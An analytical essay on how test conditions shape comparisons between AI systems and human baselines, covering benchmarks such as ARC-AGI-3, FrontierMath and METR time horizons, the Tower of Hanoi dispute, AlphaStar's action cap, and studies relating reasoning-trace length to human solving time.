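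The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that a system beats the test when it matches human action efficiency on games it has never seen. Astra did this in September with the adapter. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, and had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

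Astra needed about half as many actions as people did, but this may also be weaker evidence about human ability than it seems. Participants earned $5 for finishing a game, however many keys they pressed, and had other games waiting. A press took a fraction of a second, while working out its effect beforehand might have taken a minute. Pressing the key to see what happens is then the sensible strategy, just as taking a single sample is best when acting is quick. A few participants restarted levels to finish them in fewer moves, but they earned nothing extra for it. Paying people for every move they saved would show how much of Astra's lead comes from limits on what people can do and how much from the way ARC Prize paid them.

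## How test conditions change the comparison with humans

ARC Prize published what it paid its participants, how long they had and how many tries they got. Most test designers publish much less. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks for answering questions about images and found a human baseline in 49. Of these, 28 do not give the number of people tested, only one gives a time limit and only one gives the screen resolution. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) assessed 115 human baselines for AI models against a checklist of good practice and found most of them neither rigorous nor well documented. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) list the usual faults as small or easily recruited samples, people and models answering different questions, and scores without a margin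 of error.

Kang and colleagues point out that if a careful study is reported too briefly, nobody else can repeat it or tell whether it was fair to the machine. The details matter most when a score helps to decide whether a model is dangerous. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose that developers who test chemical and biological knowledge describe the people they tested, how they recruited them and got them to do their best, and how the people's test differed from the model's. Developers with no human baseline would have to explain why and offer another comparison.

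All this would be a formality if scores hardly depended on the conditions, but the conditions can decide who wins.

### Who takes the test

GPQA is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When David Rein and colleagues built it in 2023, they tested people who had PhDs or were working towards them. These people got 65% right on questions in their own field. On questions from another field they got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%, which was above the people working outside their field and well below those working within it. Models have since overtaken both groups, and Romero and colleagues put the best ones at 85 to 88% on a selected part of the set where experts average about 70%.

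People can also take a test together. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI gave 23 of the problems to about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams of four or five. The teams had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined.

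Together, the eight teams in Epoch AI's contest solved 35% of the problems. If each team had had an independent 19% chance at every problem, together they would have solved about 81% (1 − 0.81⁸). The teams must therefore mostly have solved the same problems, and more teams of the same kind would have added little. More time might have added a lot, because a team that worked on all 23 problems together had less than 12 minutes for each in the four and a half hours allowed, and mathematicians can spend days on problems like these. Epoch AI didn't test people working alone, so the contest doesn't show how one good mathematician would have done.

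Romero and colleagues want to replace such hand-picked groups with everyone alive. They start from test questions with known results, such as those from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They then ask a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and language. The difficulty of a question is

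L = −log_B(p),

where p is that share and B is a number they fit separately for each ability. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten could answer has difficulty 1, and one that only one in a hundred could answer has difficulty 2. Suppose half of the pupils in a sample answer a question correctly, but the model estimates that only a fifth of all people would. The difficulty then rises from 0.3 to 0.7. On the corrected scales, current AI systems stand higher in knowledge, relative to people, than in other abilities.

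The estimate is the weak step. Romero and colleagues checked it by predicting a whole sample's results from those of a smaller group within it, and their best method had low errors. But they can't check the last step, extending the estimate to the whole world, in the same way because nobody has tested a sample of the world's population. The estimates also come from the kind of system that the scale is supposed to measure.

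### Time to look, and something to look with

Kang and colleagues measured how much people's scores change with test conditions when the questions stay the same. They took 960 questions from ten image benchmarks and gave each two possible answers, so that guessing would score 50%. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, too short to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. The table shows the results for the 100 people who took the test online.

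| Time to see the image | Question shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| No limit | After the image | 75.8% |
| No limit | Before and after | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models Kang and colleagues tested, 13 did better than people who had only a glimpse of the image, and six did better than people who knew the question and took their time. On one benchmark, which uses photographs of everyday scenes, human scores in these two conditions differed by 24 percentage points. Knowing the question in advance added about 5 points when people had time to search the image and less than 2 when they didn't.

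Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition in the table as the standard because most models also get the question and the image together, but they warn against treating it as the best that people can do. One of the ten benchmarks, V*, asks about tiny details in large images. Its designers reported a human score of 98.95%, while Kang and colleagues' participants reached 60.6% at best, not far above guessing. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the designers used the full set of questions in its original form, but most of the gap is probably because the participants couldn't zoom in. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models of the most common type answered correctly, while no more than two in five people did under any condition. A "superhuman" score on that question reflects how the image was displayed more than the limits of human eyesight.

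Outside the laboratory, people increasingly have AI as a tool. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to the convention of considering a problem solved once the best AI system, working alone, beats a human baseline. They would also test people working with AI. The results of such teams vary. In one study the paper cites, people and AI together judged the quality of medical evidence with 89 to 96% accuracy and did better than either alone. In another, adding an AI teammate often made groups coordinate and communicate less well.

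Kulveit and colleagues object to contests between AI and people mainly because benchmarks steer what developers build, and they fear that such contests steer it towards replacing workers. The comparison can also use the wrong person, because if accountants already use AI, an accountant without it is no longer the one the software would replace. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people working without AI are still a useful baseline for tracking what a model can do unaided.

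### Practice, pay and extra tries

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported a memory test that compared a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, with university students. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. Ayumu got about 80% right and the students about 40%, but Ayumu had practiced a great deal and the students were untrained. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice at the same task, and their accuracy matched Ayumu's. Much of the reported difference between species was therefore a difference in training.

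Pay can change test results without any practice. In a 2019 study, economists including Uri Gneezy and John List gave high-school students in the United States and Shanghai 25 PISA-style mathematics questions. Just before the test, some students received $25 in cash, or a similar sum in yuan, and learned that they would lose a dollar for each question they didn't answer correctly. The American students improved substantially, but those in Shanghai did not. The economists estimated that the same improvement across the country would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in PISA's mathematics ranking. Students normally take PISA unpaid, and their scores don't affect their grades. Romero and colleagues' scale, which uses PISA data, therefore partly reflects how hard students tried.

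Models don't get bored during a test as people do, but they can be given more attempts. By late 2025, Epoch AI had found that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once across all their runs, while the best single run had solved about half as many. The single-run score is comparable to an average human team's score, and the 57% figure is closer to the combined score of all the teams. Comparing the models' combined score with one team's score would set thousands of machine attempts against one human attempt.

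### What someone can do and what they show

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says when tired, distracted or short of memory. Similarly, someone who can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head may still understand multiplication and get the right answer with pencil and paper. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), arguing that a difference in scores reveals a difference in ability only when neither side is held back by a limit unrelated to that ability.

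One of Firestone's examples concerns images that fool computer vision. Researchers can generate a pattern of coloured static that a system confidently labels as, say, an armadillo. The system has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can call the image static. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. Nearly everyone picked the machine's label more often than chance. People evidently notice some of the same resemblances, although they would not say that the static is an armadillo. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from asking people and machines different questions.

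Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or letting each side do a version of the task that suits it. Kang and colleagues put a machine-like limit on people by showing them images for only 80 milliseconds. Some of the models they tested process an image before receiving the question, much like a person who glimpses an image without knowing what to look for. These models tended to miss the same questions as the people who had only a glimpse, but the overlap was only about as large as their accuracy would predict, so it isn't much evidence that the models see the way a hurried person does.

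The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks such comparisons are often biased in people's favour. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, he argues that critics compare what machines actually do with an idealised picture of what people do. This habit, which he calls "anthropofabulation", combines treating humans as the standard with making up how well they meet it. For example, critics complain that a neural network can't give the real reasons for its decisions, though people often can't either. In a 1970s experiment, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the one furthest to the right, but explained their choice by the quality of the knit.

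Buckner's charge is a good reason to measure people before saying what they can do, but it doesn't excuse a machine's mistakes. A hospital that learns its doctors invent reasons for their decisions may still want software that doesn't.

Andrew Lampinen, then at Google DeepMind, showed that instructions and practice can reverse a comparison between people and language models. The test used sentences with one phrase nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old". To choose "are", a reader has to remember "keys" through the words in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had reported that language models did worse than people on the hardest of these sentences. But the people had received instructions and training with feedback, while the models were only given each sentence to complete.

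Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with a few examples, which was much less training than the human participants had received. The model made fewer errors than the participants and handled sentences nested more deeply than those the participants had seen. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that participants might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

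A prompt could teach a model something it didn't know, and the result would then measure how fast it learns rather than what it could already do. Lampinen's results make this unlikely, because the prompt helped even when its examples had different structures and vocabulary from the test. The human participants' improvement is harder to interpret, because they may have learned to do the task during training or may have needed a few tries to see what the experimenters wanted.

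### The Tower of Hanoi

Limits on machines can hide ability in the same way. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

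In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a test of reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, on this and three other puzzles. The models had to write out every move. They did well with few disks, but their accuracy collapsed as the stack grew, and they almost always failed with ten. Beyond a certain size they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had basic limits in their ability to reason.

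Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted a reply to Apple's paper that listed Claude as a co-author. Lawsen argued that the models had failed because they ran out of space for their answers, not because they couldn't reason. Some had deliberately cut their answers short, writing that the pattern continued in the same way. When asked for a short program that prints the moves, models got the fifteen-disk puzzle right. Lawsen also noticed that some versions of another Apple puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, had no solution, and that Apple had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen later said that the reply had started partly as a joke and contained mistakes.

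One of the mistakes concerned output length. Claude could write at most 64,000 tokens. At roughly 10 tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10,000 tokens with ten disks, 41,000 with twelve and 82,000 with thirteen. The limit therefore explains the failures with thirteen or more disks but not those with eight to ten.

Another reply was that people would fail too. Someone who understands the method perfectly but averages one slip per thousand moves has about a 36% chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake. At one slip per hundred moves, the chance is about one in 30,000. Apple's scoring gave no credit for 1,022 correct moves out of 1,023, so a slightly careless test-taker who knows the method would be expected to score zero. Slips would also explain why supplying the method made no difference.

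The psychologist Gary Marcus answered that people's failures don't excuse the models, because nobody builds a computer to be as unreliable as a person, and a few lines of ordinary code have solved the puzzle for decades. This is a fair complaint about reliability. But Apple's conclusion was about reasoning, and a test that a careful logician might fail is weak evidence that a model can't reason. People can also play with real disks, which Apple's models couldn't, so they can look at the pegs instead of remembering them. The moves follow a simple repeating rule, and at one move a second, ten disks take 17 minutes.

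In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages and found that they still failed at around eight disks, so having to give the whole solution at once did not fully explain the failures. On the river-crossing puzzle, the same models solved versions with more than 100 pairs once the researchers removed the impossible ones. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a system built on a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model made just one move, following a rule in the prompt. The system discarded badly formatted answers and repeated each call until one answer had enough votes over the others.

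If one call in a thousand goes wrong, and the mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three calls goes wrong about three times in a million, which would still mean about three mistakes over the whole tower. A majority vote of five goes wrong about once in 100 million, which leaves roughly a 1% chance of any mistake at all. Meyerson's result shows that a model that would lose its place over a thousand moves in one long answer can carry out a million if the harness tracks where the disks are. It does not show that the model could plan, because the prompt contained the plan. Long, repetitive output was still a weakness in 2026, when the strongest models made mistakes in copying long strings, so a test that requires such output also measures that weakness.

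### Human time as a ruler

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gave people and agents the same seven machine-learning research problems, called RE-Bench, and compared their scores at different time budgets. The human data came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the best agents with 32 hours. METR calculated the 32-hour human score by taking the best of several eight-hour attempts, so nobody worked for 32 hours without a break.

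The agents' scores rose quickly and then levelled off, while people kept improving, so "AI beats experts" and "experts beat AI" were both accurate summaries of the study, depending on how much time was allowed. The point at which people overtook the agents applies to the agents of 2024, which tended to get stuck after the first few hours. Later agents keep going for much longer.

In 2025 METR began to use human time to measure how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. It then has an AI agent try each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success is

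p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is how long the task takes people and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is h, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 5 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people an hour and a quarter and at 20% of those that take them 20 hours.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take the hired professionals, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code correctly in one go. The professionals are new to each task, and METR compares them with freelancers or new recruits. It expects someone who already knows the project to be faster, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace five hours of an employee's day.

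METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by about 3.3 in a year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats figures from The Information that put the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026, which multiplies the horizon by about 10 in a year. By those figures, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

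The human baseline gets weaker as tasks get longer. Each attempt at an eight-hour task takes an expert at least a day, and several people have to try it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the test, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The latest version includes much longer tasks, and most of its human times are also estimates.

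In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of the tasks were long enough to make the model fail, which left METR with little evidence of where its limit lay.

METR also has to decide what to do when people fail. If two people finish a task in 2 hours and 4.5 hours and a third gives up after 8, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, √(2 × 4.5), or 3 hours. The failed attempt suggests that the task is harder than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that counting failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47%. People also differ in speed. If METR's professionals as a group differed in speed from typical experts by as much as individuals tend to differ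 from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92.

Such errors matter much less for the trend. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be as well, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A bias that grew with task length would affect it more, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

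Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether the time a task takes people is an even measure of its difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian let difficulty for AI vary more freely with human time, and found that it hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that refinements of this type would probably leave the estimates within their published margins of error, which are wide enough that both papers could be right.

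The tools and pay of METR's participants also affect the human baseline. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that the people who did the RE-Bench tasks could use AI assistants, which shortens the human times, and therefore the models' horizons, compared with a test in which people work unaided. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* questions requiring a model to succeed half the time when people don't always manage that either. If people finish only 40% of eight-hour tasks, a model that also finishes 40% has matched them, yet its official horizon is less than eight hours. Models have improved considerably faster on a measure that compares success rates in this way than on METR's. METR has put little weight on its data about how often people succeed, because the participants had weak incentives to persist with long tasks. The objection to the 50% requirement is right in principle, but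 it depends on human success rates that might be higher if participants were better paid.

Timing people doesn't help much when the quality of the work is a matter of opinion, because nobody can say exactly when they have finished. METR's staff therefore judged the tests that models designed for them against a bar for usefulness. The staff would not have used any of the tests, but Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. That is some evidence of progress on open-ended work, though it comes from a handful of tasks and a small group of judges.

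Researchers have also measured time horizons for models that are not allowed to write out their reasoning. At the end of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models fairly easy mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons on this test had been doubling about every nine months. On METR's software tasks, where it could reason at length and use tools, the same model had a horizon of about five hours. The tasks are too different for the ratio between the two to mean much. Greenblatt also had no human times, so he asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical entrant in a mathematics competition would need. Still, the test shows what a model can do without written steps, and most people would need to write something down for a problem that takes them three and a half minutes.

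### AlphaStar and the speed limit

DeepMind made one of the most careful attempts to equalise a contest between AI and humans in the video game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, so acting quickly is a large advantage. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind said that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and took about a third of a second to react.

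Players who watched the games doubted that the contest was fair. AlphaStar's average action rate did not show its short bursts in battle, when it made well over 1,000 precise actions a minute. Human counts include many repeated clicks that do nothing, so a machine would have an advantage even at an equal count. AlphaStar could also see everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it. In a further game, MaNa beat a version that had to use the camera.

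DeepMind changed the rules for the version it described in *Nature* that October. AlphaStar had to use the camera and could take no more than 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on the game's public servers and reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. TLO, who had advised DeepMind on the limits, thought they were fair.

The cap on AlphaStar's actions removed its bursts of speed, so it could no longer win a battle simply by moving faster than any human could. Its control still didn't quite match a human's. A single AlphaStar action can select units, give them an order and choose the target, which takes a person up to three inputs, so 22 actions could do the work of up to 66 human inputs. AlphaStar also never clicked in the wrong place by accident. Even with these advantages, it had to make good decisions to beat strong players.

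DeepMind didn't try to equalise practice. In training for the January matches, each version of AlphaStar played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft. A professional who played ten hours a day for 20 years would accumulate about eight years of play. Chollet's measure counts experience, so by that measure the capped matches are weak evidence in AlphaStar's favour. They do support the narrower claim that a program with roughly human speed and a human view of the game could outplay nearly everyone who plays it.

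## How people and reasoning models decide how long to think

People have to ration their thinking more strictly than reasoning models do. A model's reasoning trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, so researchers can check whether models write the longest traces for the problems that people think about longest. They can also check whether people and models persist equally long on problems they struggle to solve.

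### Seconds against tokens

The best-known comparison is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which Andrea de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko of MIT published with colleagues in November 2025. They gave people and the model DeepSeek-R1 seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in figures, arithmetic in words, two kinds of formal logic, relational problems (if Ann is older than Bo and Bo is older than Cy, is Ann older than Cy?), short stories that require a physical or social inference, and the grid puzzles of the first ARC test.

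MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study in which researchers timed people to the millisecond. For the model, they counted the tokens in its reasoning trace, because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the effort a problem takes. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and the model, and grid puzzles took the most.

De Varda (2025) reported an average correlation of 0.57 within a task between the length of a model's reasoning trace and the time people took, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.92 across individual problems pooled from all seven tasks, and 0.97 across the seven task averages.

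The within-task correlation of 0.57 is the most informative figure. Any measure that separates a one-line sum from a grid puzzle will correlate well across such different tasks, and the 0.97 rests on only seven points. Much of the 0.92 must come from differences between tasks, since the correlation within them is so much weaker. A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in human times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The similarity is still real, and nobody trained the model to produce it. De Varda and Fedorenko noted that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and suspected that the actual computation happens in some form other than words. They did not conclude that such models recreate human intelligence.

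### Three letters and the replies

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published three critical letters in early 2026, each with a reply from de Varda's team. Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike. He compared a bird with a car, which both take longer to reach a more distant town but move by different means. De Varda's team replied that the similarity was an empirical regularity worth explaining, and that their claim was about which problems take more work, not how people or models solve them.

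If a longer reasoning trace reflects the work a problem needs, shortening it should lower accuracy. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* by varying the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from high down to no trace at all. Accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit ones, which take people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that developers trained such models on examples that pair harder problems with longer solutions, so the models reproduce the pattern whether or not they need the extra steps.

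They also point to Centaur, a language model that its developers promoted as a guide to theories of human cognition. It predicted people's choices well, but in a memory test it repeated 256 digits without a mistake, far more than a person's working memory can hold.

The experiment shows that the model did not need its trace for most of these problems. It is weaker evidence that trace length never reflects the work a problem requires, because a model that already gets nearly every sum right has little room to improve by thinking longer. De Varda's team replied that trace length is correlated with accuracy, and that models write more for harder sums when difficulty is judged by what makes a sum hard.

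In the third letter, the psychologist Yueqing Hu argued that a reasoning trace may work as scaffolding. Each token affects what the model writes next, but the words need not describe the computation behind them. De Varda's team answered that the length of a trace can be a good measure of how much computation a problem takes even if the trace doesn't describe that computation accurately, just as people's reports of their own thinking are useful without being accurate.

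Good evidence supports Hu's worry about content. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which 30 to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had little effect on the answer, and another in which strings of dots worked as well as written reasoning. A model still performs about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whatever the token says, so a longer trace takes more computation. But if half the steps make no difference, a token count overstates how much computation the answer required.

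### Turning the effort up

Hu and Tianhong Wang then tested whether a model becomes more or less like people when its user asks it to think harder. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), they ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort on six of de Varda's seven tasks, leaving out the grid puzzles. The human data ranged from 24 people on 32 syllogisms to 310 people on 84 relational problems. At every setting, the correlation with human times averaged about 0.51 within a task and was about 0.89 across tasks.

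Hu and Wang conclude that models learn how to distribute their effort in training and that a user's setting hardly affects that distribution. This conclusion is weakly supported because the setting hardly affected the length of the traces either. On sums, the high setting produced about as many tokens as the low one. Hu and Wang had written that in such a case an unchanged likeness between models and people would be uninformative. They nevertheless treat the setting's failure to change trace length as a finding that it caps how much the model may write but doesn't control how much it does write.

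This may be true only of fairly easy problems. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested the same two models on 198 GPQA questions and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten choices per question. On these questions, the low and medium settings did make the models stop sooner. Finished lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than high-effort runs cut off at the same length. Most of this advantage came from having finished, and high-effort runs allowed to finish could be more accurate still.

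Hu and Wang's results on arithmetic are a better answer to Vankov and colleagues, because a model that wrote long answers to everything would not produce them. They compared harder problems with easier ones in four ways: subtraction with addition, carrying with no carrying, three numbers with two, and two digits with one. Across both models, both formats and all three settings, the harder kind produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying also made the larger model write significantly more, and people take significantly longer, when the problems were in figures, but the effect was weak for both when the problems were in words.

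Hu and Wang also describe an earlier experiment by Hu on smaller models that developers had trained to imitate the traces of a reasoning model. The average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34, although the small models still wrote at length. The likeness to human times therefore seems to depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers. If it came from copying long solutions to hard problems, training by imitation should have preserved it, though a small model may be a poor imitator.

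### The same puzzle, solved and failed

A correlation across problems cannot show how a person or model behaves once a problem proves difficult. Two solvers might both average ten minutes on the same hard puzzle, even if one sometimes gives up early and the other always keeps working. To look for this difference, Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data released by de Varda's team and others, comparing successful and failed attempts.

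The main test compared 4,091 attempts by people on 400 ARC puzzles with 1,637 attempts by six open-weight reasoning models. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, and the two gpt-oss models. On these puzzles alone, the models' trace lengths only loosely followed the human order of difficulty. Rank correlations were between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five models that Wang could compare fully.

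Averages over all the puzzles would be misleading, because hard puzzles take longer and people fail them more often. Suppose ten people try an easy puzzle, and nine solve it in 2 minutes while one fails after 1 minute. Ten others try a hard puzzle, and one solves it in 8 minutes while nine fail after 5. Successful attempts lasted longer on each puzzle, but averaged over both, successes took 2.6 minutes and failures 4.6.

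Wang therefore compared attempts at the same puzzle with the equation

log t = α + βc + β_M(c × M) + agent + puzzle + error.

Here t is the time or number of tokens, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The agent terms remove the average length for each model and for people, and the puzzle terms remove it for each puzzle. The coefficient β is the difference in log t between people's correct and wrong answers, and β_M is how much larger or smaller that difference is for models.

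When Wang fitted the data for people alone, the coefficient was +0.24, so a successful attempt lasted about 27% longer than a failed one at the same puzzle. For models alone it was −0.27, so a successful trace was about 24% shorter than a failed one. When Wang fitted both together, β_M was −0.66 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.50), meaning the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people. The result held under several other statistical methods, and failed traces were longer for every model with enough data.

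The failed traces also read differently. Compared with successful traces of similar length, they contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm".

### Where the pattern weakens

Wang ran the same analysis on two of de Varda's other tasks. On the short stories, the models' coefficient was −0.33, and the people's was +0.10, which was not clearly different from zero. The difference between people and models was again significant.

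The relational problems gave a different result. When Wang analysed people and models separately, both took longer when they succeeded, with coefficients of +0.42 for people and +0.31 for models. In the joint analysis, the models' coefficient became −0.50, and the difference from people, −0.97, was the largest of the three tasks. That difference is also the least reliable of the three, because the joint analysis gives each problem a single difficulty and only 348 of its 13,888 attempts came from models. If some problems are hard for models but not for people, the extra length they cause will look like an effect of failing. Each model also made only five to eight mistakes.

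On the grid puzzles, by contrast, about 85% of the models' attempts failed. QwQ-32B solved 20 of 400. Only 119 of gpt-oss-20b's 400 answers were readable enough to mark, and the data included only 43 attempts by Qwen3-235B-Thinking, four of them wrong. Because each model tried each puzzle only once, Wang compares a model that solved a puzzle with another that didn't, which can't show whether a single model writes more when it fails.

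Another difference is that the human times include editing the answer grid on screen, whereas the token counts stop before the model writes its answer. When Wang controlled for the number of edits, the human coefficient fell from 0.24 to about 0.13, so roughly half the extra time on successful attempts was associated with extra editing.

DeepSeek-V3, a model without a separate reasoning trace, also wrote longer answers when it got relational problems wrong, so at least some of the pattern may have little to do with deciding how long to think.

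### Why stop early?

Wang uses resource rationality to interpret the results. On this view, people give up when more thought no longer seems worth the effort. Suppose a person spends 2 minutes on a puzzle and has a 50% chance of spotting a promising rule in that time. Five more minutes then give a 60% chance of solving the puzzle with a promising rule and a 5% chance without one. If a solution is worth 10 minutes of the person's time, continuing is worth 6 minutes on average with a promising rule and half a minute without one. Since continuing takes 5 minutes, the person should go on only with a promising rule. Out of 100 attempts, 30 succeed after 7 minutes, 20 fail after 7, and 50 are abandoned after 2. The successes take 7 minutes and the failures average 3.4.

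A solver that loses almost nothing by spending more time should behave differently. Suppose it has a 10% chance of finding the answer in each minute, recognises the answer when it appears, and stops after 30 minutes if it has found nothing. It will solve the puzzle 96% of the time, and its successes will take just under 9 minutes on average. Every failure will last 30 minutes, because only success ends the search early. Long failed traces are therefore not in themselves evidence that a model thinks badly, since they may result from sensible persistence when computation is cheap.

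It is hard to show that people stopped because progress looked unlikely. Boredom could explain the short failures, but not the long ones. In the slowest quarter of failed attempts, people made a median of 79 edits to the grid, compared with 16 in the fastest quarter, so many who failed had worked hard. Low stakes are harder to separate from Wang's explanation because the value of a solution and the chance of progress are part of the same calculation. If a solution were worth only 5 minutes, the person in the example would give up even with a promising rule. Cash bonuses improved American students' scores on a mathematics test, so people might well have kept going longer here for more money.

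A third possibility is that the successes and failures came from different people. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* reports an eye-tracking study in which more able participants spent proportionally more time studying a puzzle before looking at the possible answers, and adapted more as the puzzles got harder. If more able people are both slower and more often right, successful attempts will last longer even if nobody gives up. Both this explanation and the resource-rational one predict Wang's finding that the gap was largest on the hardest puzzles. The released data don't identify participants, so Wang couldn't compare each person's successes with their failures.

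Some people who fail quickly may have misread the rule, confidently drawn the wrong grid and moved on, rather than given up. The word "disengage" in Wang's title implies that people knew they hadn't solved the puzzle, but the analysis records only whether they had. Asking participants how sure they were, and paying some of them more, would help to tell these two explanations apart.

Research on memory supports the idea that people can judge when to stop. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes work on recall by Callaway's team, which found that people use the feeling that they know an answer as a signal to continue a search that is likely to succeed and to stop one that isn't. But recalling a fact is much simpler than discovering a rule, so the result doesn't show that people judge their chances equally well on a grid puzzle.

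### Whether models fit their effort to the problem

Wang proposes testing whether a model's long failures are worthwhile by giving it the same puzzle many times with randomly chosen token limits. If its chance of success rises with the limit, persistence is worthwhile on average, even though some long attempts fail. If the chance levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra text is wasted.

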